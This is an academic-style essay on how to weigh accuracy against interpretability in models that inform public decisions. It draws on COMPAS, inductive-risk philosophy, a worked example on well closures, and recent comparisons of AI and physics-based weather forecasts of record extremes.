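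Popular methods do badly on these requirements. Schuster and Boge cite a study of many methods, none of which fully met the requirement for similar cases. In another study, most saliency maps looked very similar for a trained network and an untrained one filled with random numbers. SHAP and LIME are two widely used methods that score how much each input contributed to an answer, and in some studies their results have rarely agreed.

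Meeting the requirements would not make an explanation correct either. Usually nobody knows the true explanation, so several methods can agree and all be wrong, as can several simulations that share a mistake. Schuster and Boge did no experiments of their own and leave it to future work to find out how often methods that meet the requirements are right. For now, added explanations are better for raising suspicions to test than for showing that a model is sound. Even Rudin allows that an added explanation would have exposed an X-ray network that was picking up a label for the type of machine.

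### Advice that people can contest

The argument from public justification holds however often models are wrong. A parliament's decision binds people who did not ask for it, and they are entitled to object with reasons. For that they need something specific to object to, such as a doubtful assumption or a false entry. If the advice to parliament comes from an opaque model, they can object only to the model's track record, and in new conditions it has none. Kaminski and colleagues warn that technology assessment may inherit this opacity from its models.

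Residents near a planned nuclear waste site, for example, may know of an old well that is on no map. If the agency has simulated the groundwater, the residents can ask whether the simulation includes the well and demand a new run if it doesn't. If the agency has instead used a network fitted to drilling data, the network has no list of wells for them to check. The agency can tell them that the network did well at other sites, but that doesn't answer their question about this well.

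COMPAS needs more than 130 entries for each defendant. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, the chance of at least one mistake is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or 73 per cent, and Rudin reports that such mistakes sometimes decide who gets bail. She compares it with a list of three rules that uses only age, sex and the number of earlier offences. With three entries the chance of a mistake is 3 per cent, and defendants can check the entries themselves. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to take this into account separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing. A parliament that combines a model's result with other considerations likewise needs to know which of them the model already includes.

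But COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Based on its documentation, Rudin believes people could understand it if the owner published it, so publishing it would be enough, and nobody would have to give up a more accurate model. People have to choose between reliability and comprehensibility only when nobody can follow the calculation itself.

Explanations added to a model give people little basis for contesting its decisions. A bank may tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. She knows how to get a loan, but not whether the bank was right to count her debt the way it did. Rudin also noted in 2018 that European data protection law left it unclear whether an explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

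Most citizens could not check even a readable model, and Schmidt and Blatt would leave the checking to certifiers. That may be the better way to check accuracy, but some disputes are about what a model should calculate. D'Alembert objected that Bernoulli had calculated the gain to the state, although individuals bore the risk of dying. He could object because he knew what Bernoulli had calculated and how, and certifying the calculation as accurate would not have resolved his objection. Raising such objections takes only a few critics who can read the model and whom the government has not chosen. The argument from contestability is therefore strong for public decisions that rest on disputed aims, but weaker for a patient with a suspected tumour, who may well prefer an accurate diagnosis to one she can contest.

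### Clear and wrong

Readable models can mislead people, just as a comprehensible theory misled surgeons into removing too much tissue. Caruana and colleagues warn readers that their own model could do this. Its age curve shows the risk of dying from pneumonia jumping at 67 and 86 and falling after 100. Readers can easily think of reasons, such as people retiring at about 65 or doctors treating the very old differently. The researchers say they cannot yet tell which features of the curve are real, and they suspect that the fall after 100 is not.

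This refutes the view that understanding a model shows it to be reliable, but not Scorzato's weaker claim that people who don't know a model's assumptions cannot plausibly judge its reliability. The argument from repair still holds where someone knows enough to recognise the mistake, as the doctors did with asthma, so it is weaker in new conditions than in old ones. The argument from contestability is hardly affected, because a mistake is easiest to contest when everyone can see it.

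A readable form may also stop people from looking for faults. A points score that fits on one page resembles the scores doctors have used for decades, and users may mistake this familiarity for understanding. Caruana and colleagues admit that it is tempting to read their curves as causal, though the curves show only correlations. This problem weakens the argument from repair most, because that argument relies on readers who search for faults, and only experiments with users can show how many do. The argument from contestability is less affected, because opponents of a policy have a motive to search. Scorzato's argument is not affected, because the number of assumptions in a model does not depend on readers' confidence.

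Scorzato argues that people need to know a model's assumptions but do not need to trace each step from input to output. In a large simulation, a few equations can determine millions of operations, and people who know the equations know what the result depends on. A demand that people follow every step might rule out most of modern science along with neural networks, since nobody can follow the arithmetic of a climate model.

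This is convincing for a simulation of planetary orbits. It is less convincing for CovidSim, which has 940 parameters and whose original code did not reproduce its published results on one of the machines researchers tested. Scorzato's reply works only if such small details make no difference. His argument still holds as a matter of degree, since some simulations are closer to neural networks than others. The argument from repair holds up better, because builders can add a missing relation, as atmospheric scientists did after they learned of the ozone hole.

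The harm to contestability is greater. According to Kaminski and colleagues, one of the main criticisms of simulations is that audiences usually cannot understand the computing process. They also note that policies based on simulations can become the centre of political disputes. Residents near the waste site can question a published list of equations, but to find out whether their well changes the result, they need the code, a large computer and a specialist willing to rerun the simulation for them.

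## Whether the priority is a value choice or can be settled by evidence

London's case for opaque models rests on the cancers that a readable model would miss. The residents near the waste site object that they cannot easily find out whether their well changes the result. People who agree exactly on how often each model errs could still disagree about which concern matters more. Many philosophers conclude that choosing between reliability and comprehensibility requires a value judgement. Others reply that evidence can often settle the choice, because the two aims do not conflict in the case at hand or because one plainly matters more for the task.

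### How strong the evidence has to be

The first view goes back to an argument about science in general. Evidence never proves a scientific claim completely, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. People want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

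The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*. He pointed out that a rule for accepting claims makes sense only once someone has put a value on each possible outcome, including the two mistakes. Suppose that accepting a false claim does harm $a$, rejecting a true one does harm $b$, and correct decisions do none. If the claim has probability $p$, accepting it has an expected harm of $(1-p)\,a$ and rejecting it one of $p\,b$. Someone who wants to keep expected harm low should therefore accept it if

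$$p > \frac{a}{a+b} .$$

If selling a poisonous drug is 99 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, the probability $p$ that the drug is safe has to exceed 99 per cent to justify selling it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, anything above 50 per cent is enough. Laboratory tests can help to establish $p$, but not how bad one mistake is compared with the other.

One objection is that scientists could report $p$ and leave the rest to politicians. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the claim that the probability is 0.9, so the problem returns. This reply seems weak, because a forecaster can give a 30 per cent chance of rain without working out how harmful it would be if the right figure were 35. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but she defends his conclusion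 for people who advise policymakers. She relies partly on the form in which advisers have to communicate their results. For instance, an assessor may believe that the chance of a shortage is between 60 and 70 per cent, while the parliament's guidelines reserve "likely" for anything above two thirds. In choosing whether to use the word, the assessor has to risk either a false alarm or a shortage for which nobody prepared.

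Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives a better answer to the objection. Scientists take inductive risks well before they have a probability to report, when they choose methods, decide which data are sound and interpret the results. Politicians never see most of these choices. Her example is animal studies of dioxins, a group of widespread pollutants. Some animals develop cancer even without a dose, so researchers have to decide how much higher the cancer rate must be in dosed animals before they blame the chemical.

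Suppose researchers test 1,000 harmless chemicals and 100 that cause cancer. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, they will wrongly identify about 50 of the harmless ones as carcinogens. Suppose they also catch 80 of the harmful ones. With the same tests at a stricter 1 per cent level, they would wrongly identify only about 10 harmless chemicals but catch only about 56 harmful ones. Manufacturers would prefer the stricter level, while people who live near a factory would prefer the laxer one. Douglas notes that a better study, such as one with more animals, can reduce both false alarms and missed carcinogens. More evidence can therefore make the value judgement less important, though somebody still has to choose a level.

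Douglas argues that values may influence only how much evidence is enough and which risks of error to take. They are not themselves evidence, so a ministry's wish that a chemical be harmless is no reason to believe that it is. Similarly, a citizen's right to advice she can understand is no reason to believe that a comprehensible model is accurate.

### Values in machine learning

Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, extended the argument to machine learning. He examined programs that predict whether offenders will commit new crimes, and a Wisconsin court's ruling on using such a program in sentencing. He argues that developers have to make choices at many points, and that these choices involve trade-offs that reflect values. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, list the main choices: what the program should predict, which data represent the task, how much accuracy to give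 up for interpretability, which measure of fairness to use and how to present the results. Biddle thinks some of the trade-offs would remain even with unlimited research and money, though he does not commit himself on which.

His argument applies well to the choice between an opaque and a readable model. Choosing the opaque one risks trusting it where it fails, and choosing the readable one risks giving up correct answers. These mistakes often harm different people. In London's example, choosing the readable model harms patients whose cancers it misses, while in the pneumonia project the opaque model would have harmed patients with asthma.

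Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, argues that values partly determine how much opacity matters. She thinks the problem comes less from a model's hidden workings than from *link uncertainty*, a lack of outside evidence connecting the features the model relies on to what it is meant to represent. The stronger this evidence, the less the opacity matters. But someone has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that decision carries inductive risk.

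In the pneumonia project, for example, the researchers assumed that patients with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, which was false for patients with asthma. Because a mistake about this could have killed people, the researchers needed more evidence for the assumption than they would have in a harmless application.

Sullivan also compares COMPAS with an invented program, HRisk+, which estimates a person's risk of cancer. The two programs are equally opaque, and both use the postcode. Suppose one district contains an old toxic-waste site, which raises the risk of cancer, and also has heavy policing, which raises the risk of arrest. A doctor can reasonably tell a patient from this district that she needs extra screening because people who live there often get cancer. A judge who refuses someone parole because his neighbours are often arrested owes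 him a reason that concerns him personally. The prisoner therefore needs to know more than the patient does about how the program reached its answer.

She also makes the stronger claim that people with more at stake need to know more to count as understanding a result. In her example, a woman who urgently needs a flat, and who may face discrimination, has to know more about a housing website's recommendations than a man who has six months to look. This is doubtful, because if both read the same explanation, they seem to understand the recommendations equally well, and the woman just has more reason to demand a better explanation. The difference hardly matters to an assessor, because on either account the amount of transparency to demand depends on what is at stake.

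### When there is no hard choice

Grote and Buchholz accept that values enter machine learning in many places. They deny that the choice between accuracy and interpretability always needs moral or political ones. On their analysis, a trade-off exists only under two conditions:

- T1: someone has to choose between two aims that cannot both be met.
- T2: the choice is hard, because each option is better in some relevant respects and neither is as good as the other in all of them.

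Their example is a government that wants to evaluate a policy. A randomised trial gives the most trustworthy estimate of the policy's effect, but it assigns some participants to a treatment that seems worse. If another kind of study were equally trustworthy and treated everyone fairly, the government would face no trade-off.

Grote and Buchholz know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Mathematicians have proved that a model generally cannot satisfy two particular statistical measures of fairness together, though another philosopher has argued that slightly modified versions of these measures are compatible. A similar proof for interpretability would be hard to construct because interpretability, unlike accuracy, has no precise definition. Grote and Buchholz nevertheless assume for the sake of argument that the conflict exists in general, and look for cases in which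 one of the conditions fails.

Predicting reoffending is their example of a failure of T1. Rudin's three-rule model is about as accurate as COMPAS, so a court can use an interpretable model without losing accuracy. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) also reports that a simple linear predictor does as well as COMPAS, as do people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. This similar performance is good evidence that the extra complexity adds little, but it gives no reason to think that any of these methods predicts well.

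This solution works for structured data whose features are meaningful to people, such as age or the number of prior offences. But Grote and Buchholz concede that machine learning is most useful for data without this structure, such as images.

For such data Grote and Buchholz look to T2, and their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its later versions use large neural networks that nobody can interpret. Biologists want to understand how proteins fold as well as predict the result, so the two aims conflict here. But nobody is close to understanding folding, and biologists can treat each predicted shape as a hypothesis and test it by experiment. Grote and Buchholz conclude that prediction comes first for now, and that researchers should use whichever model predicts best.

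Preferring prediction to understanding is also a value judgement, but it concerns how best to reach true beliefs. Grote and Buchholz claim only that it need not involve any moral or political aim. Their claim is more open to objection in public decisions. Before anyone can compare COMPAS with a three-rule model, a government has to decide that courts should predict arrests at all, rather than ask which kind of help would prevent new crimes. Grote and Buchholz's solution applies only after that decision.

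Grote and Buchholz also discuss cases in between. In one, researchers built a neural network for mammograms that compares parts of a new image with typical parts it has learned, and shows the doctor which areas it used. Its accuracy comes close to that of the best models, but someone still has to decide whether any loss is small enough to accept. Grote and Buchholz admit that "interpretability" has changed its meaning here, since the model is still a deep neural network.

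Grote and Buchholz also suggest that researchers could first make a discovery with an opaque model, then learn which of its parts matter, and later train a simpler model to reproduce its answers. When they wrote, nobody had tried this on AlphaFold. It would also be of limited use in new conditions, because the simpler model would probably copy the opaque model's mistakes.

### From scores to values

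Even a proven conflict between accuracy and interpretability scores would leave open whether the things people care about conflict. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, argues that researchers and policymakers often skip this step. He starts with what the formal trade-off amounts to. Let $H$ be all the models that developers could choose from, $I$ those that count as interpretable, and $L(h)$ the error of model $h$ on the available data. Since $I$ is part of $H$,

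$$\min_{h \in I} L(h) \;\ge\; \min_{h \in H} L(h) .$$

The best interpretable model can't outperform the best model overall, but it can match it. Requiring interpretability noticeably reduces performance only if no interpretable model comes close to the best one, and whether that is true in a given field has to be measured.

When an interpretable model does score lower on accuracy, the score may measure the wrong thing. In US healthcare, developers wanted to identify the patients with the greatest medical needs and used spending on care as a stand-in. Spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients. A model that predicted spending slightly better would not necessarily have predicted need better, so an interpretable model with a lower score might have identified the neediest patients just as well. Interpretability may also fail to serve its purpose. Fazelpour cites a study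 in which people lost trust in a prediction when they learned that it came from a simple decision tree, although developers often recommend such trees to earn trust.

A model also usually works alongside people. Fazelpour adapts an example with two programs, A and B, and a human expert, here a doctor. There are two equally common types of patient. The numbers are average errors, so lower is better.

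| | Type 1 | Type 2 | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Program B | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Doctor | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Doctor and A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| Doctor and B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A doctor works in a team with either program A or program B, and each type of patient is handled by whichever of them is better with that type. Program A is more accurate than B, but the doctor does better with B, because B is good with the patients the doctor is poor with. Fazelpour uses this example to argue, against London, that a hospital that cares only about accurate decisions may still be right to choose a less accurate model. That model may sometimes be an interpretable one, because doctors find it easier to combine with what they know.

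The example assumes that someone knows whether the doctor or program B is better with each type of patient, but in new conditions this knowledge may be out of date. If the hospital reversed the correct division, sending type 1 patients to the doctor and type 2 to program B, the average error would be 0.70, which is worse than the doctor or either program alone. Seeing what a program relies on could help the doctor notice that the division no longer makes sense, but the example does not show how often this happens.

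The balance can also shift over time because, as Rudin argues, users may improve a readable model faster than an opaque one. Fazelpour doesn't claim that all conflicts disappear in this way. For instance, giving more people a say can improve a decision but also delay it.

### Whether a novel domain can be well specified

Grote and Buchholz limit their claim to cases where the domain and the task are well specified. They don't define the phrase, but their examples suggest that developers need to know what the model should predict, where people will use it, and how well it does there. In a new domain, the first requirement is easy to meet, but the other two are harder. A city may know exactly what it wants predicted, such as the number of cars on each road in 2040, but it doesn't know what its traffic will be like then, and no model has been tested in those conditions.

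Grote and Buchholz measure accuracy on held-out data. If those data come from the old conditions, two models that are equally accurate on them may differ in accuracy under the new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences even between copies of a single model. A city whose two traffic models are equally accurate on old data therefore cannot be sure that choosing the readable one won't reduce accuracy when conditions change.

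The choice may still not need a value judgement. If the models perform equally well on the old data and nobody has a reason to expect the opaque one to cope better with driverless cars, the readable one has an advantage and no known disadvantage. The choice is harder when the opaque model performs better on the old data, because part of its lead may come from relations that will still hold after the change and part from accidental cues that won't.

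The AlphaFold solution works in new conditions only where someone can check the results before relying on them. A newly discovered protein is a new condition too, but a wrong prediction about it does little harm if an experiment reveals the error. A planning office could likewise use an opaque model to search thousands of bus timetables for ten worth trying out on a few streets. It could not use one this way for the sea wall designed for 2080, because nobody can check the predictions for that year before the wall is built.

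Even the prediction of reoffending may not stay well specified. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2024), in *Making a Murderer*, argue that programs such as COMPAS may cause some of the crimes they predict. For example, a high score might lead to a longer sentence, which could make it harder to find legal work afterwards and so make reoffending more likely. Data from before the program's introduction would then no longer describe the people it is used on.

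A planner who knows that the price of petrol will rise, and by how much, can test both traffic models on past price rises. When less is known about what will change, evidence alone can settle less, and Grote and Buchholz accept that some cases may have no purely epistemic solution. They also leave out foundation models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers train these on much of the internet, so it is often unclear whether a correct answer comes from general ability or memorised training data, and even accuracy becomes hard to define.

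### A choice between two models

Suppose an agency has to decide which private wells to close because of a pollutant and cannot afford to test every well. It has an opaque model and a readable one. The government is about to approve an irrigation scheme that might change how groundwater flows. The invented figures below show how many wells out of 100 each model would get wrong.

| | Flow stays the same | Flow changes |
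|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | 8 | 25 |
| Readable model | 11 | 16 |

If the chance of a change is $p$, the readable model is expected to make fewer errors when

$$11(1-p) + 16p \;<\; 8(1-p) + 25p ,$$

which means when $p$ is above 25 per cent.

Suppose the agency also thinks that letting well owners see why it closed their well, and object, is worth accepting one additional error per 100 wells. Counting this benefit subtracts 1 from both of the readable model's figures, and the threshold falls to 2/12, or about 17 per cent. If the agency valued the benefit at more than three errors, it should choose the readable model even if the flow were certain to stay the same.

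A more cautious agency could ignore $p$ and choose the model whose worst result is least bad. The worst result is 25 errors per 100 wells for the opaque model and 16 for the readable one, so the agency would choose the readable model whenever a change is possible at all. This rule can lead to more errors overall. If the chance of a change were one in a thousand, an agency facing a thousand such decisions would typically accept three extra errors per 100 wells in 999 of them to avoid nine per 100 in the other.

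So far every error has counted the same, but leaving a polluted well open is a different mistake from closing a clean one. Suppose that after a change in flow, the opaque model leaves 5 polluted wells open and closes 20 clean ones, for 25 errors, while the readable model leaves 12 polluted wells open and closes 4 clean ones, for 16 errors. If leaving a polluted well open is $k$ times as bad as closing a clean one, the harm is $5k+20$ for the opaque model and $12k+4$ for the readable one. The opaque model does less harm when $k$ is above 16/7, or about 2.3. Someone who worries mainly about polluted water should then choose the opaque model even if the flow is certain to change, although it makes more errors.

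### Which numbers evidence can supply

The agency can measure the error rates for the present flow by testing a random sample of wells. It has no such sample for the changed flow. It could test both models on left-out districts where earlier schemes diverted groundwater, which is useful evidence if the new scheme resembles the old ones. The result depends heavily on these figures. With $g$ for the opaque model's lead if nothing changes, $r$ for the readable model's lead if the flow changes, and $v$ for the value of being able to object, all in errors per 100 wells, the threshold is

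$$p^* = \frac{g - v}{g + r} .$$

With $v=0$ and $r=9$, as in the table, the threshold is 25 per cent. If the opaque model would make 18 errors after a change instead of 25, $r$ falls to 2 and the threshold rises to 60 per cent. In new conditions, $r$ is usually the number people know least about.

The chance of a change in flow is also a factual matter. Hydrologists can estimate it from the local rock and from what happened elsewhere, but they cannot repeat the scheme many times to see how often the flow changes. Their estimate therefore depends partly on judgement, and Douglas's point about earlier choices applies to it. A hydrologist deciding whether an earlier scheme is similar enough to count as evidence should consider the consequences of being wrong.

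Evidence can supply part of $k$. Doctors can estimate how many people would fall ill from a polluted well, and economists can estimate what a household pays to get its water elsewhere. But no study can show how many households should bear that cost to spare one person an illness. Studies also can't show whether the agency should minimise expected errors or guard against the worst case, though calculations like the one with a thousand decisions can show the consequences of each rule.

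The value of being able to object has two parts. The first is that owners who know their wells will sometimes correct the agency's mistakes. The agency can count these corrections, and they belong in the readable model's error rate. Counting them again in $v$ would unfairly favour that model. The second part, which does belong in $v$, is the claim that owners are entitled to object whether or not they turn out to be right. A survey can measure how many owners care about this, but not how much it ought to count against errors that affect other people.

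These value judgements do not always affect the choice. Suppose the agency's board members all want to minimise expected errors, but some think that being able to object is worth nothing and others that it is worth two errors per 100 wells. Their thresholds are 25 per cent and about 8 per cent respectively. If the hydrologists put the chance of a change at 40 per cent, the whole board should choose the readable model. If they put it at 5 per cent, the whole board should choose the opaque one. The board's disagreement matters only if the estimate falls between the two thresholds or is too vague to place above or below both. For a scheme unlike any before it, the hydrologists may be unable to say more than "somewhere between 5 and 40 per cent", and then the choice depends on what the board members value.

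## How AI and physics-based models perform beyond past weather and climate

In the example with the wells, the hardest figure to find was how much better one model would perform than the other once conditions changed. Weather forecasters can measure something close to this. Some of their models calculate the weather from the equations of physics, while others are neural networks fitted to past weather. Both kinds cover the whole globe, and forecasters can see within days which forecast was closer. Every year some places have record heat, cold or wind, so forecasters can test whether neural networks fail outside the range of their data while physics-based models stay accurate.

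### Record heat, cold and wind

The first global test of this kind seemed to favour physics-based models. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The learned models were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

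For each cell of a global grid and each calendar month, the team found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any value beyond these in the test years 2018 and 2020 counted as a record. Over land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. There were far fewer separate weather events, since one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

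Over all the weather of 2020, the AI models mostly did better than HRES. GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller errors for temperature at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all three models had smaller errors for wind at nearly all lead times. But for record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest for forecasts less than five days ahead. The pattern was the same in 2018.

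The learned models generally forecast hot records too cool and cold records too warm, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues think these models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. Physical equations have no such cap. Three papers from October 2026 cast doubt on this evidence, which would otherwise be a strong reason to prefer equations in new conditions.

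### Why scoring only the records rewards exaggeration

Suppose a town's record high is 40°C, and ten days look exactly alike in advance. The temperature reaches 37°C on nine of them and 42°C on the other. Anna forecasts the average, 37.5°C, every day, while Ben forecasts 42°C every day.

On the day the record falls, Anna is wrong by 4.5 degrees and Ben is exactly right, so anyone who scores only that day will prefer Ben. Over all ten days, their average squared errors are

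$$\text{Anna: } \frac{9 \times 0.5^2 + 4.5^2}{10} = 2.25 \qquad \text{Ben: } \frac{9 \times 5^2}{10} = 22.5 .$$

Ben's error is ten times as large, because he raised nine false alarms that the first score did not include. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that it affects the comparison between the two kinds of model. Developers usually train learned models of this type to keep the squared or absolute error small, which pushes their forecasts towards the middle of the possible outcomes, like Anna's. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, which can include extremes that do not occur.

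The errors that grow with the size of the record have a similar explanation. If the best forecast for a group of days is 38°C, it is too low by at least 2 degrees on every day above 40°C and by at least 4 degrees on every day above 42°C. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even a perfect forecast of the average would therefore underpredict by more when more extreme days are selected. Growing errors alone do not show that there is a cap on the forecasts.

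Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma, so they compared the models on false alarms as well as misses, and scored cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES did better in these checks too, so its advantage did not come solely from scoring only the records that occurred. However, other ways of counting false alarms gave a different ranking.

### Misses and false alarms

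Biegert, Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer learned model, Aurora, on the weather of 2022. They used the same reference data for all four models and again measured records against the years 1979 to 2017. Their miss and false-alarm rates, pooled over forecasts one to ten days ahead, imply the following results for every 100 heat records that occurred.

| | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
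|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES correctly forecast the most records, but it predicted about one and a half times as many as occurred. The learned models predicted far too few.

Which model is best depends on the score. HRES generally had the smallest errors on the records that occurred, as in the earlier study. Biegert and colleagues also used a score that covers false alarms, and on it HRES did considerably worse than all three learned models at longer lead times. If the record is 40°C, the penalty under this score is 3 points for forecasting 41°C when the temperature reaches 39°C, but only 1 point for forecasting 39°C when it reaches 41°C. The imbalance has a mathematical reason, since the score's designer wanted forecasting the average to be the best strategy. But a city that loses lives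 in unexpected heatwaves has no reason to treat a false alarm as three times as bad as a miss.

If a missed heat record does $k$ times as much harm as a false alarm, HRES does less harm than Aurora when

$$47k + 99 < 73k + 11 ,$$

which means when $k$ is above about 3.4. A city with many old people living alone may put $k$ at 20. A factory that has to stop production at every warning may put it at 1. Forecasters can measure every number in the table, but the choice of $k$ is partly a value judgement, another case of inductive risk. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that their score may not reflect users' preferences where a miss costs more than a false alarm.

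The table also makes the models look more different than they are. If the record is 40°C, a forecast of 39.9°C counts as a miss when the temperature reaches 40.1°C, although it would be a useful warning. A weather service that thought Aurora predicted too few records could issue a warning whenever Aurora's forecast came within a degree of the record. It would then have fewer misses but more false alarms. When Biegert and colleagues used the observed outcomes to correct each model's forecasts statistically, HRES no longer had a consistent lead. They conclude that the four models' forecasts contain roughly the same information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contain somewhat less, and that the models differ mainly in how often and how strongly they predict extremes.

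### Forecasts that give probabilities

A weather service can leave the choice of $k$ to its users by forecasting probabilities. It produces an ensemble, a set of perhaps fifty slightly different forecasts, and reports the share in which the record is broken. Each user can then choose the probability at which to act, based on how bad they think a miss is compared with a false alarm. Someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad would act at 10 per cent or above.

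Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that this is also the fairer way to compare the models, because both kinds then produce the same type of forecast. They tested two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. To score forecasts of whether a record would be broken, they mainly used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if not). The score covers every day, including days without records, so a model can't improve its score by exaggerating the chance of a record.

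For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble, and WeatherGen scored 21 per cent better. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of the records that occurred were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded all the physics-based forecasts made only 12 hours earlier.

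Some of this deficit arose because the physics-based forecasts lay too close together, a well-known fault that has little to do with physics and that weather services routinely correct. After Wessel and colleagues applied a simple correction fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, only 9 to 16 per cent of the records lay above all the forecasts, as few as for the learned ensembles. The learned ensembles still had better Brier scores. A buyer should therefore compare forecasts after such corrections, as a weather service would issue them.

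Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with the same physics-based ensemble, also for 2022, and included cold and wind. Their main score assesses only the part of each forecast that lies beyond the previous record, and it includes every case, whether or not the record was broken. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18 to 34 per cent better for heat and 34 to 41 per cent better for cold. Ten days ahead, they scored 2 to 10 per cent better for heat and 9 to 17 per cent better for cold.

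The results for wind were more mixed. Two days ahead, three of the learned ensembles were 16 to 19 per cent better, while the fourth, a deliberately small model, was 29 per cent worse. For winds far beyond the old record, two of those three lost their advantage at longer lead times.

Much of the advantage on heat came from days when no record was set. About 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's improvement two days ahead came from giving less probability to records that did not occur. On the records that did occur, its forecasts were about 3 per cent worse than the physics-based ones by a related measure. Avoiding false alarms matters because people stop responding to warnings that keep proving wrong, but a parliament that asks whether AI can foresee unprecedented heat probably wants to know how well it forecasts the records that do occur. The evidence on that is limited for the most extreme heat,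 since only 28 cases in 2022 went far beyond the old records, and some of these may belong to the same heatwave. For extreme cold there were 203 such cases, and two days ahead all four learned ensembles did better than the physics-based forecasts on the events themselves.

### Which data count as the truth

Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell, so researchers check forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather. Their choice of reconstruction can determine which model has the smallest errors. Van Velthoven and colleagues reassessed the single forecasts for 2020, changing only the data they checked them against. For heat and cold records two days ahead, the three learned models had smaller errors than HRES against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors against ECMWF's analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts.

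Zhang and colleagues mostly checked the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's analysis. This common practice avoids penalizing a model for differences between the two datasets, but it also means the models were tested slightly differently. Their finding on wind is more robust, because HRES had smaller errors on wind records whichever dataset Van Velthoven and colleagues used, although this comparison again scores only records that occurred.

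The two reconstructions differ most on record events, which matter most here. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in ECMWF's analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the learned ensembles lost most of their advantage over the physics-based ensemble, which had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. To resolve the disagreement, Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against data from 5,778 weather stations, and the learned ensembles' scores for record heat were 7 to 19 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's. ERA5 and ECMWF's analysis both use data from these stations, so the check is not completely independent, but neither learned ensemble was trained directly on the station data.

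These studies show that learned models do not always fail beyond the historical record. For heat, the best learned ensembles now look at least as good as the physics-based one, but for wind this is still unclear. Each ensemble comparison covers a single year.

A local record is also a fairly mild kind of novelty. London had never reached 40°C before 2022, but global training data include many such temperatures from elsewhere. Van Velthoven and colleagues make this point themselves, and add that weather can be unfamiliar without breaking a record. For now, Zhang and colleagues recommend running AI and physics-based models side by side.

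### From weather to climate

According to *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026), a climate projection is more than a very long weather forecast because it estimates how averages and extremes change when people alter greenhouse gases, airborne particles or land use. Nobody has data from most of these conditions, and, as with the sea wall, the outcomes come too late to guide the decision.

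*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes the first round of the AI Model Intercomparison Project, which tests how learned models perform beyond their training data. Six groups entered eight models, some of them with physics-based parts. Each model received observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice extent, and had to simulate the atmosphere from late 1978 to 2024. Developers could train their models only on ERA5 data up to 2014, which left ten years for testing.

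The learned models reproduced the climate of these decades as well as a conventional physics-based model did, although some underestimated the warming. The organisers also asked for runs in which the whole sea surface was 2 or 4 degrees warmer. In these runs the models' predictions diverged despite their good fit to the past, as with the two survival curves. There are no observations of such a world to check the predictions against, so Henn and colleagues suggest using physics-based models as a guide to what is plausible.

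### Carbon dioxide as a clock

The project did not allow carbon dioxide as an input because its concentration has risen so steadily that a network can use it to infer the date. The network can then memorise when the major El Niños occurred, for example, instead of fitting a relation that would predict the next one. Like the hospital's identity in the pneumonia study, this cue improves results on past data but is useless or harmful elsewhere.

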